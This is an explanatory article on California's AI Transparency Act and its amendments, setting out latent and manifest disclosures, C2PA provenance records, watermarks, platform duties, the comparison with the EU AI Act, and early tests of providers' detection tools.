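# "Latent disclosure" and "manifest disclosure" in California's AI Transparency Act

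## The 2024 law: a required hidden record and an optional visible label

California's AI Transparency Act is a state law on marking the pictures, video and sound that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce. The version that the governor signed on 19 September 2024 required providers to include a latent disclosure, which is information about the content's origin that is present in the content but that a person does not easily perceive. Providers also had to offer users a manifest disclosure, which is a label that a person can easily perceive and that identifies the content as AI-generated. Users could decline the label. Only the latent requirement remains today, because a second statute, SB 1000, ended the manifest option. CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, lists SB 1000 as becoming law on 30 September 2026.

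Generative AI systems produce new text, images, video or audio resembling the material they were trained on. Provenance is where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. Much provenance information is stored in metadata, the descriptive data attached to a file. A photograph's metadata might include the camera, the time and the exact location. Metadata can help prove that a picture is what it seems to be, but it can also reveal who took it, a risk the Act's privacy rules address.

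The bill was a response to deepfakes and fraud. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, described recent cases. Fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread on X, and a Californian school had found that sixteen eighth-graders were victims of similar fakes. A company in Hong Kong had lost $25.6 million after a video call on which every participant but the victim was fake. Between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire had received calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the primary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) added the "liar's dividend": once people know how good fakes are, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. A hidden record in a file would not have done much for the victim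 of a live video call. Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, told the Senate committee that marking would not prevent every abuse but would give some protection.

### Two definitions, one line between them

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) defined "manifest" as "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person" and "latent" only as "present but not manifest".

Because the second definition is just the negation of the first, no mark could fall between them. If something was in the content at all, it was manifest or it was latent. And the line ran through human perception, not through engineering. A caption across the bottom of a video was manifest, as was a spoken notice at the start of a sound clip. A metadata entry was latent, and so was a watermark, here meaning an invisible signal in the pixels or the sound itself. One technique could land on either side: a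 logo blended into a picture is manifest at full strength and latent once it is too faint for people to notice. (The signed record that engineers call a C2PA manifest is, for all its name, latent.)

Because the definition of "manifest" uses "or", a label that was easy to perceive was manifest even if it was hard to understand. A small unexplained icon in the corner of an image was therefore manifest, but it might still have failed as a manifest *disclosure* because the Act separately required that a reasonable person could understand the label.

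### What each disclosure had to do

| | Manifest disclosure | Latent disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The user. The provider had to offer the option. | No one. The provider always had to include it. |
| Which content | Image, video or audio that the system "created or altered" | AI-generated image, video or audio that the system "created" |
| What it conveyed | That the content is AI-generated | The provider's name; the system's name and version number; the time and date of creation or alteration; a unique identifier |
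| Who or what could read it | A reasonable person: clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium | The provider's own detection tool |
| Industry standards | No rule | Consistent with widely accepted ones |
| Removal | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult, as far as technically feasible | The same |

The latent disclosure could carry its four items directly or through a link to a permanent website. The Assembly committee explained that a small or low-resolution picture may not have room for the full record, whereas a provider can repeat a short link many times across an image so that some copies survive cropping. The four items did not include a plain statement that the content is AI-generated, so a reader of the record would infer that from the name of the system.

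Technical feasibility limited how hard each disclosure had to be to remove. The looser phrase "technically feasible and reasonable" applied only to the four items of information. A provider could therefore argue that it was unreasonable to fit a version number into a particular format, but it could not use that phrase to justify leaving out the latent disclosure or to excuse a detection tool that failed to read it. In the manifest option, "reasonable" described only the person who had to understand the label.

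The two duties were also worded differently. Providers had to offer a visible label for content that the system "created or altered", but had to add the hidden record to content that it "created". If a user uploaded a real photograph and had the system remove a bystander, the provider plainly had to offer a visible label, but the 2024 text did not settle whether it also had to add the hidden record. The wording of the duty itself suggests that it did not. However, the record was to give the time of "creation or alteration", and the licensing rule referred to disclosures in content that a system "creates or alters". A broad reading of the duty makes better sense of these other provisions.

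The law required providers to offer users the option of a manifest disclosure, but users could not decline the latent disclosure. The law firm Jones Day's summary for clients, *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content*, wrongly described both as options that providers had to offer users.

### The detection tool

Because people cannot read the hidden record unaided, each covered provider also had to offer a free detection tool that let users check whether the provider's own system had created or altered an image, video or sound recording. The tool had to accept uploaded files and web addresses, and to have an interface through which other software could call it. It had to be open to the public, but the provider could set reasonable limits on access to guard against demonstrable risks to the security of its system. The provider also had to collect feedback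 on the tool and use what was relevant to improve it.

Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, objected to the whole idea, arguing that AI detectors were bad and that one prominent detector had judged parts of the United States Constitution likely to be machine-written. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasonably replied that this example concerned text and that a general detector has to guess from style, whereas a provider looking for its own output knows exactly which mark it put there. The provider can also keep a log of everything its system has produced, perhaps as cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from each file), and look for a match. However, a negative result from one provider's checker is no evidence that a picture is real, since another company's system may have made it.

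The privacy rules divided provenance data into two classes. System provenance data concerns the type of device or service used, or the content's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be tied to a particular user. The tool had to show any it found. Personal provenance data contains personal information, or unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a user, and the tool had to withhold it. The fourth item in the latent disclosure, an identifier, may have belonged to this second class if it led back to an account. The law would then have required the identifier in the file but barred the tool from showing it.

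Providers could not collect personal information from people who used the tool, except the contact details of those who gave feedback and agreed to be contacted. They also could not keep submitted files longer than they needed to comply with the law, or keep any personal provenance data found in those files.

### Who was covered, and what a breach cost

The duties fell on a "covered provider", which the Act defined as a person that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. Those visitors or users did not have to be Californians. An image generator with a smaller audience fell outside the Act, regardless of how convincing its fakes were.

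TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the definition of a generative AI system included systems that write text, but the duties applied only to images, video, audio and combinations of them. A chatbot company with two million users was therefore a covered provider, but it had nothing to mark until its system produced images, video or audio. The Assembly committee's reason for leaving out text was that no one could yet embed disclosures in it at scale.

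The Act also exempted any product or service whose games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences were "exclusively non-user-generated". This covered a film service showing its own catalogue, but probably not a game in which players generate their own images, given the word "exclusively".

A covered provider that licensed its system to others had to require by contract that they keep the system able to include the latent disclosure. The law did not require such a clause for the manifest disclosure. If the provider knew that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer include the latent disclosure, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The committee presented this as a light-touch approach to open-source software, whose code anyone can change.

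A provider owed a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, so a thirty-day fault led to a penalty of at least $150,000. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue and recover legal costs if they won. If a licensee kept using the system after losing its licence, the same officials could seek a court order and legal fees, but not a penalty.

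### How the drafts arrived at the pair

The January 2024 version of the bill used neither "latent" nor "manifest". It was one sentence stating the Legislature's intent that consumers should have a way to easily determine whether generative AI had created "images, audio, video, or text".

The California Legislature's draft of 20 March made both marks compulsory. It required a "visible disclosure" and an "imperceptible disclosure" in images, video and multimedia, only the visible one in text, and only the imperceptible one in audio. The draft still did not clearly separate the two, because its criteria for the visible disclosure included entries in the file's metadata. It also set up a state registry of providers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill largely followed a federal proposal, the AI Labeling Act of 2023.

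Industry groups first objected to the requirement to watermark text. A coalition including the trade association TechNet told the Senate committee that no program could do this. It added that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken all the watermarking methods then available and had planted false marks on images. The California Legislature's May draft dropped the registry but continued to require both marks, including on text. TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), a letter dated 11 June, still opposed the bill and objected to visible and imperceptible watermarks in all content.

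The decisive rewrite came nine days later, in the California Legislature's draft of 20 June. The visible disclosure became a "manifest disclosure" that the user could choose, and the imperceptible one became a "latent disclosure" with a list of required contents. The draft also removed the word "text" from the labelling duty, the only one of the two duties that had mentioned it. The Assembly committee that made these amendments called the latent requirement "more important by far". It also noted that the bill deliberately avoided the word "watermark" so that providers could choose another method. This helps explain why the final definitions describe what a person can perceive and name no technology.

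The June draft used "other digital content" where the earlier ones had "multimedia", and the committee warned that someone could read that phrase as covering text again. The draft also left both new terms undefined, as did the California Legislature's July draft, whose main change was to let city attorneys and county counsel sue for the penalty. The Legislature's draft of 19 August defined both terms and limited the duties to image, video and audio content. It also dropped the requirement that the hidden record show which parts of the content the system had made or changed, and required the remaining four items only as far as technically feasible.

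The final round of amendments before passage added "and reasonable" to the feasibility limit, extended the revocation deadline from 72 hours to 96, and introduced the entertainment exemption and the security limits on access to the tool, according to the draft-by-draft comparison in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024).

### One picture, no label

Suppose an image generator has three million monthly users in September 2026, when the 2024 rules are in force after a delay that Mayer Brown (2025) reported. A user asks for a realistic picture of a flooded street. The provider offers a visible "AI-generated" label, but the user declines it, downloads the picture and posts it on a social network.

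The provider had met the manifest disclosure requirement by offering a visible label, so the picture could lawfully look like any photograph. The file still had to contain a latent disclosure. As far as was feasible and reasonable, this had to give the company's name, the generator's name and version number, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent page. The law did not require the user's name or the wording of the request.

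Someone who came across the post would have seen nothing unusual. To learn more, they would have had to suspect that the picture was AI-generated, guess which company's system had made it, and submit it to that company's tool. The tool could read the record only if it was still in the posted copy. The 2024 text did not require the user or the social network to keep it there, so its survival depended on how well the provider had met the requirement to make it hard to remove.

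## How a hidden disclosure is made, and how it is lost

A company preparing to make latent disclosures could put the information in metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the content, or in a watermark, which is embedded in the pixels or sound. Metadata has room for everything the Act required, but many websites discard it. A watermark is much harder to lose, but it can hold a few words at most. A company can also compute a code from the content, called a fingerprint, and store it elsewhere to recognise a copy that has lost its metadata.

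### A signed record, step by step

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, according to its news page. Users see C2PA records under the name Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), dated January, describes how software creates these records.

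The image generator first computes a hash of the finished file, a short code that will almost certainly change if the file is altered. When the record, called a C2PA manifest, is embedded in a JPEG, it has to go ahead of the image data, so the hash skips the space it will occupy. The generator then lists facts about the picture, called assertions, such as what made it and when. The hash of the file is also an assertion. Next, the generator lists a hash of every assertion in a document called the claim, which it signs with the signer's private key. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, which the generator embeds in the file or stores separately.

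If someone later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, that program writes a second C2PA manifest describing the edit. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, explains that the new record contains a hash of the old one, so that tampering with the earlier history also shows. (Eddan Katz leads policy at Encypher, a company that develops provenance infrastructure.)

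To check a picture, a program recomputes the hashes, tests the signature, and looks at the certificate that identifies the signer. C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. If everything matches, the reader knows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the record is true. By design, the specification does not rate provenance data as good or bad, and Katz warns that skilled attackers can create records containing false statements. He also objects that the industry polices itself, since firms such as Adobe make the signing tools and help decide which signers to trust.

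A signature can also lapse, because a C2PA manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. A time-stamp from an outside authority keeps the manifest valid indefinitely by proving that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. The standard recommends a time-stamp but does not require one. Since the Act required a disclosure that was permanent or very hard to remove, a provider that left out the time-stamp would have taken a needless risk.

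### Why a C2PA manifest is latent

C2PA uses "manifest" as a noun, as in a cargo manifest, whereas the Act used it as an adjective. A C2PA manifest in a picture's file is not visible to someone looking at the picture, so attaching one did not meet the separate duty to offer users a visible label.

Some websites show a small "cr" badge that viewers can click to read the record. When the website draws the badge, the badge is part of the page rather than the picture, and the record is still latent.

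### One record, field by field

In the flooded street example, the generator could be version 3.5 of Text2Image, made by Fabrikam. Both are sample names from C2PA's July 2026 guide, *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content*, which follows version 2.4 of the specification. The identifier below is a sample from version 2.3 of the specification.

| What the Act required | Where it goes in the C2PA manifest | Entry |
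|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | The signer's certificate, or a custom field | Fabrikam |
| System's name and version number | `softwareAgent`, with `name` and `version` | Fabrikam Text2Image, 3.5 |
| Time and date of creation or alteration | `when` | 2026-09-14T14:30:00Z |
| Unique identifier | The C2PA manifest's own identifier | urn:c2pa:F9168C5E-CEB2-4FAA-B6BF-329BF39FA1E4 |
| Creation or alteration (part of the system and time items) | `action` | `c2pa.created` |

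The provider's name may be missing, because the minimum record for a new AI picture has no field for the company behind the system. The certificate identifies the signer, which is enough if Fabrikam signs its own output. But if another company runs the generator under licence and signs with its own certificate, Fabrikam's name may appear only if it happens to be part of the product's name. The guide suggests custom fields for extra information, and a careful provider would use one for its name.

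A smaller problem is that the C2PA specification's format for describing software requires a name but makes the version number optional. A file could therefore pass every C2PA check and still lack the version number that the Act requires.

In other respects, the record goes further than the Act. Its `digitalSourceType` field holds a standard value for media made entirely by a trained model, which identifies the picture as AI-generated, as the Act's four items did not. An optional section describes the AI model. If included, it must give the model's type, a rule that also appears in Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto*, a published code file for version 2.4. Providers can also record the user's prompt, though C2PA cautions that prompts may contain personal information and advises getting the author's consent.

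If Fabrikam's system had altered a real photograph, the record would begin with `c2pa.opened` and a pointer to the original, followed by an action such as `c2pa.edited`. It could also include the location of the change. One sample in the guide gives the coordinates of a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle from which an AI tool had removed a tree.

### Watermarks, and why a link is enough

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google DeepMind built for Google's AI-generated images. After a generator finishes an image, a neural network called an encoder makes small changes across its pixels. A second network, the decoder, can later detect the watermark and read a string of bits from it. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

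The version that Google offers to partners, SynthID-O, carries 136 bits. That is enough for 17 characters of plain text, but the name "Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5" needs 23. C2PA advises software to set aside 25 kilobytes at first for the signature part of a record alone, about 1,500 times as much. This starting allowance is generous and isn't the size of a typical record, but the gap is still large. The other published watermarks that Gowal and colleagues tested carried between 32 and 256 bits. Designers cannot simply add more bits, because a larger payload makes the mark easier to see or damage.

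The Act allows the disclosure to use "a link to a permanent internet website", so the watermark needs to carry only a number. The provider's tool reads the number and looks up the matching web page, which lists the company, system, version and time.

A C2PA manifest's identifier has 128 bits, which would just fit into SynthID-O's 136, but a shorter number is safer because the spare bits can be used to correct errors. Without correction, a single misread bit leads to the wrong page or to none. If the decoder had a 99.9% chance of reading each bit correctly, and errors were independent, it would get all 136 right only 87% of the time. A 64-bit number would leave 72 bits for error correction and still provide nearly two billion possible values for each of Google's ten billion images and frames.

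It is less certain that a bare number counts as a "link", a word the Act did not define. A strict reader might require an actual web address in the image. The Assembly committee's 2024 description of a short link repeated many times across an image suggests that legislators had something close to this in mind, and a number that the provider's tool turns into an address serves the same purpose. Either way, the record is available only as long as the website is. If Fabrikam goes out of business and its pages disappear, even a perfectly preserved watermark can no longer lead anyone to the record.

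Fingerprints take up no space in the picture, because the provider computes them from the content and keeps them in a database. A fingerprint alone therefore could not have met the latent duty, which required the disclosure to be present in the content, but it can still help a checking tool recognise a picture. Gowal and colleagues found that a watermark reader is more likely to miss a marked picture, while a fingerprint search is more likely to match the wrong one, and that wrong matches increase as the database grows. Because storage costs money, they also expect companies to keep fingerprints for a limited time, which fits poorly with a law that called for permanence.

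### What survives ordinary use

Signed metadata does poorly on the Act's requirement that the disclosure be hard to remove. A C2PA signature shows that someone has tampered with a record, but it does not keep the record attached to the file. According to Katz, the record is most often lost when a website discards it during upload or a program discards it while converting the file to another format. A screenshot also loses the record, because it is a new file. From 2027, California bars large platforms from stripping records that follow the standards, but that rule will not stop screenshots from losing them.

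There is good experimental evidence on how well watermarks survive editing. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, marked them with SynthID-O and with competing published methods, and applied 30 common changes such as cropping, compression, colour filters and added text. They set each detector to wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a thousand. For several of the detectors, the table gives the share of marked pictures each still caught.

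| Watermark | Bits carried | Caught after edits of random strength | Caught after edits of the greatest strength tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| WAM | 32 | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 78.8% | 68.8% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70.2% | 60.3% |

These are Google DeepMind's results for its own product, and they cover only still images. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand is tolerable for a journalist checking one picture, but a platform that scanned a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about a thousand of them.

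The California Legislature's June 2026 committee analysis of SB 1000 is much more pessimistic. It calls watermarking a technology in its infancy and says that common screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can strip the marks relatively easily, though it reports no test. That description fits some of the weaker watermarks in the table, but SynthID-O survived nearly all of the ordinary edits that Gowal and colleagues tried.

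Researchers have shown that determined attackers can remove or forge watermarks. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They note that giving outsiders access to a detector helps attackers, which is probably why the Act lets providers limit access to their public tools.

A watermark can also end up on a genuine photograph or video. The committee analysis describes someone putting one through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the watermark. A checking tool will then report it as AI output, which would help anyone who wants to discredit it. An intact C2PA manifest could show that the system had opened an existing picture. Once a website has discarded the manifest, only the watermark remains, and it is easy to mistake a picture that passed through the system for one the system generated.

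Gowal and colleagues suggest guarding against forged marks by also requiring a picture to match a stored fingerprint. This would catch someone who copied a watermark onto an unrelated photograph, but not the trick the committee describes, because the AI system produced that file and the provider would have its fingerprint.

A photograph of a deepfake can also carry a valid signature. Katz notes that if someone points a camera that signs its photographs at a deepfake on a screen, the camera will accurately record that it took the picture.

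### How many providers marked their output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular image generators. They made at least two images with each, inspected the files with detection software, and read the companies' documentation and any public code. Only 19 of the 50 (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata, five of them following the C2PA standard, and eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both. The researchers would have missed any watermark that its maker had neither documented nor published a detector for, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

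Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the 40 services built on existing models. Six of the eight watermarks came from an open-source library that popular free models use, and the services carrying them had not disclosed them. Five of those six appeared in only some images. These services seem to have inherited a watermark without choosing to, which is a poor basis for meeting a legal duty.

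Adoption grew as the duty approached. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, though that count covers uses of every kind, not just AI generators. In July TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee. In August Adobe phased in the automatic attachment of C2PA metadata to content that people create or edit with AI in its products, and its *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) cites new regulations as the reason. Katz wrote that month that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had indicated that they would adopt the standard, but that Midjourney, a popular image generator, still attached no C2PA manifest. Rijsbosch and colleagues had found ordinary, unsigned metadata in Midjourney's images.

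### Was C2PA enough on its own?

Katz calls C2PA the leading option for complying with the Act, but notes that the Act does not name it. A provider could argue for relying on C2PA alone. The Act required the latent disclosure to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards, and C2PA is the obvious candidate. It can hold all four items. The Act also required durability only as far as was technically feasible, and a provider could say that nobody knows how to make metadata survive a screenshot.

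That last step is weak because the Act's test applied to the disclosure, not to the technique the provider picked. If a provider could feasibly have added a watermark that survives a screenshot, it could feasibly have made its disclosure harder to remove. Google had added such watermarks ten billion times by 2025, so a large company would have struggled to call it infeasible for images. A smaller company had a stronger case, since SynthID-O was available only through partnerships. But even the worst-performing published watermarks in Gowal and colleagues' test survived about two-thirds of the edits, while an embedded C2PA manifest does not survive a screenshot. The argument is less settled for sound, which their test did not cover.

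A watermark alone may also be inadequate, because a company's private design may not count as consistent with accepted standards. Rijsbosch and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues, and Katz all favour combining techniques. Katz's employer has an interest in that conclusion, but the other two groups reach it independently. The C2PA standard also provides for combining techniques, by defining a "durable" Content Credential as one that a watermark or fingerprint can help a reader find again in an online store of records. "C2PA alone" can therefore mean either a C2PA manifest embedded in the file without these backups, which is a doubtful way to meet the Act's test, or the standard used with them, which is a much stronger one.

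Suppose Fabrikam had used all three techniques on the picture of the flooded street, and a stranger now has only a screenshot of it. The C2PA manifest is gone, but Fabrikam's tool reads the watermark, looks up the number it carries and retrieves the original record. If the watermark is too damaged to read, the tool can search for a matching fingerprint. The hash in the recovered record will not match the screenshot, because it was computed from the original file. The record shows where the picture came from, but it will not show later edits, such as a changed name on a street sign.

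## Delay, wider duties and the first weeks in force, October 2025 to August 2026

The 2024 law put duties only on the companies behind AI generators and on those that licensed their systems. A social network could delete the hidden record from pictures its users uploaded, or keep the record without telling viewers about it, and not breach the Act. The Legislature responded with *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that the governor signed on 13 October 2025. It added duties for large websites that distribute content, for sites that offer AI models for download, and for makers of cameras, phones and recorders. It also moved the start of the Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

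### A later start, timed to Europe

The new date was the day on which the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act were due to begin. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: to coordinate with the EU, and to give AI companies more time to build the technology. The influence ran in both directions. In a statement that the Office of Senator Josh Becker published in August 2026, the three academics who chaired the EU's working group on marking said that California's law had played an instrumental role in negotiating their own rules. (The statement dates the start to 1 August, but the statute says 2 August.)

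The California and EU deadlines soon diverged for systems already on sale. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026), in June 2026 the EU gave generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. California made no such exception, so a popular image generator launched in 2025 needed latent disclosures there four months before it needed machine-readable marks in the EU.

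Industry groups thought even the later dates were too early. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025), the Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill regulated before the tools for compliance were widely available or even fully developed. The association said it had published its own standard for labelling AI-generated media, but that standards take time to be adopted. The complaint was fair for cameras, few of which sign their pictures, but weaker for websites, since software that reads C2PA manifests already existed. Amendments in September 2025 had also removed several of the proposed duties and postponed the one for device makers to 2028.

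| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Covered providers | Include a latent disclosure, offer a detection tool and, until 30 September 2026, offer a manifest disclosure |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and do not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures |
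| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a latent disclosure on recordings, switched on by default |

The rule for download sites deals with open models, which anyone can run on their own computer. It covers any website or app that lets Californians download a generative system's source code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether or not they pay. A site breaks the rule only if it acts "knowingly", so it probably does not have to test every model that people upload. It may also struggle to tell whether a model complies, because the program that runs the weights writes the metadata, and the same weights could comply in one program and not in another.

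The $5,000 penalty applies to all the new groups, but the sentence that makes each day a separate violation lists only covered providers, large online platforms and device makers. So it is unclear whether a download site's penalty also grows daily.

### What platforms must do from January 2027

A large online platform is a public-facing social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or stand-alone search engine that distributes content to people who did not help create it and had more than 2,000,000 unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months. A messaging service counts as a mass messaging service if a user can send something to more than 100 others at once. Internet access and telecommunications services are excluded.

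The Legislature rewrote the platforms' duties before they began, in AB 2713, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which a platform must do four things:

1. Detect whether any provenance data is embedded in, attached to or otherwise associated with the content it distributes.
2. Reliably indicate whether that data, or a digital signature, identifies the content as generated or substantially altered by AI, or as captured by a device. The interface must also make clear whether provenance data and signatures exist, and name the AI system or device where there is one.
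3. Let users inspect the system provenance data, by displaying it, linking to a site that displays it, or offering the data as a download.
4. Avoid knowingly stripping system provenance data or signatures from content that people upload to the platform, that it distributes, or that people download from it, as far as this is technically feasible.

If the picture of the flooded street reaches a social network with its C2PA manifest intact, the network must report what the manifest contains and leave it in place. The network does not have to work out whether AI made a picture that arrives with no record. Nor will social networks have to embed AI markers in posts, although Gonzalez, the managing editor of *Compliance Week*, wrote that they would.

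The platform can also ignore any data that neither complies with nor works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate here too. If a provider relied on a private watermark, social network users might see no indication of where its pictures came from, even if the provider's own checker recognised them perfectly.

A record can also become invalid while it is still attached. If a platform compresses an uploaded picture, the picture no longer matches the hash in its original C2PA manifest. The platform could solve this by adding a second C2PA manifest that describes the compression, but AB 2713 does not explicitly require this.

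### Why the Legislature revised the platform rules

AB 2713 arose from a concern about piracy. The 2025 text allowed platforms to meet the inspection duty by letting users download a copy of the content with its record attached. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), copyright owners had told Wicks privately that this would make it easier to copy films and music. The law gave platforms a reason to offer such downloads but did not require them, because platforms could comply in two other ways.

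Wicks first proposed making the downloads subject to federal copyright law. The committee went further, replacing the download of the content with a download of the provenance data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to something else. GovBuddy's summary still describes the abandoned version, although the statutory text below it is correct. The Recording Industry Association of America, an opponent of AB 853, supported the revision. CalMatters (2026) lists no opponents, and the final votes were 40–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly.

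The ban on stripping originally covered content that people uploaded or the platform distributed, but did not mention downloads. A platform could have shown the record on its own pages and then let users download copies without it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supported AB 2713 because it closed this gap.

Two less noticeable changes may matter more. The 2025 text covered only provenance data "embedded into or attached to" content, and the new text adds data "otherwise associated with" it. This seems to cover a record stored online that a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to, which is often the only provenance data that survives a screenshot. The old definition of provenance data would have weakened this addition because it included only data in the content or its metadata. SB 1000, signed the same day, removes that limit, according to CalMatters' text of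 the bill.

The other change concerns what a platform's interface must "reliably" indicate. The April 2026 draft required it to indicate whether AI had generated the content, which no platform can know from a record that may be false or missing. Since the August amendments, the interface has to indicate only whether the record identifies the content as AI-generated, so a platform that accurately passes on a false record meets this duty.

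### A hidden record for genuine recordings

From 2028, makers of cameras, video cameras, voice recorders, and phones with a camera or microphone must let users include a latent disclosure in what they capture, giving the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. Until then, a latent disclosure under the Act is a sign that an AI system was involved. After that, a latent disclosure on a photograph from a new camera will be evidence that a device captured the scene.

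Users can switch off the camera's record, unlike the one an AI generator adds. The camera's record also does not have to include a unique identifier. Both differences make sense for someone photographing a protest or a crime, who may not want others to trace the picture. Someone who leaves the record on can better rebut a claim that a genuine recording is fake.

The statute does not cleanly divide content into real and fake, although the Assembly committee describes the combined laws as a plan to label AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and display both labels online. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) similarly anticipates "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial". The device duty covers only devices that the maker first produced for sale in California in 2028 or later, and only as far as the technology and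 widely adopted specifications allow. People will keep using older phones for years, so a picture without a record could be a genuine photograph from one of those phones or an AI fake that has lost its record. A camera can also attach a valid record to a photograph of a deepfake.

According to an analysis that LexBlog quotes, one reason for including device makers in the law is that there are few of them, so "enforcement becomes more feasible".

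### Europe's rules and the December deadline

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the provision, which covers text as well as images, video and audio. The table compares it with California's rules as they stood on 2 August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
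|---|---|---|
| Content to mark | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| Providers covered | Those with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Those of any size |
| What the mark must convey | Provider, system and version, time and date, identifier | That the content is artificially generated or manipulated |
| Visible disclosure | Providers had to offer users a label | Organisations using AI must disclose deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
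| Public checking tool | Required | Not named in Article 50, but part of a voluntary code |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower) |

The duty to disclose deepfakes falls on the organisation that publishes them, not on the maker of the generator. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) points out that the extension to December did not postpone this duty, which has applied since 2 August.

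Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the marking rule. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the code commits them to a marking system that includes digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Much the same combination offers the best chance of meeting California's durability test. The metadata must include a time-stamp if the system has access to the time. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata.

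A provider that follows the code would still need to add its name, the system's version and a unique identifier to satisfy the Californian Act. The code requires basic metadata recording whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, and only encourages richer details.

The two laws differ most on text. California left it out as impractical to mark, while the EU included it. In July, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) found that robust ways of marking text were still limited. Companies have begun to try, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude.

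The EU's extension ended on schedule on 2 December 2026, and the marking duty now covers older systems too. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking and detailed rules for making detectors work together. It also describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the first national enforcement body for the AI Act to start operating.

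### The first test of the checking tools

California's rules had no such grace period, and many companies seem not to have complied on time. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the digital rights group WITNESS looked for the public detection tools of 13 companies and ran 243 tests. They chose companies whose traffic exceeded California's threshold, according to estimates from the analytics services Semrush or Similarweb. These included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as makers of synthetic presenters, such as HeyGen, and of music, such as Suno.

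Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Among the others, only one company's detector correctly identified every image from its own generator.

The missing tools are the more serious finding for legal compliance. The Act required a free public tool from the first day, and although it allowed providers to limit access for security reasons, it did not allow them to offer no tool at all. The researchers could have overlooked a tool, but one that two specialist organisations cannot find is of little use to the public. It is also somewhat uncertain which companies the Act covered, because outside traffic estimates do not prove a company's actual user numbers. The finding relates to the law as it stood in August. Since 30 September, SB 1000 has allowed providers to direct users to a suitable third-party tool, so the lack of a dedicated one is no longer enough to suggest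 a breach.

The detectors' mistakes are harder to interpret, because a detector may miss an image if the generator never added a record, if the record was lost before the image reached the detector, or if the detector failed to read it. If the file came straight from the generator, a miss suggests that the company breached either the latent disclosure duty or the duty to make the record readable by its own tool. If the file is a screenshot or an edited copy, whether the company breached a duty depends on what was technically feasible. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for detectors, and a court would need to know which company's tool failed on which file, and why.

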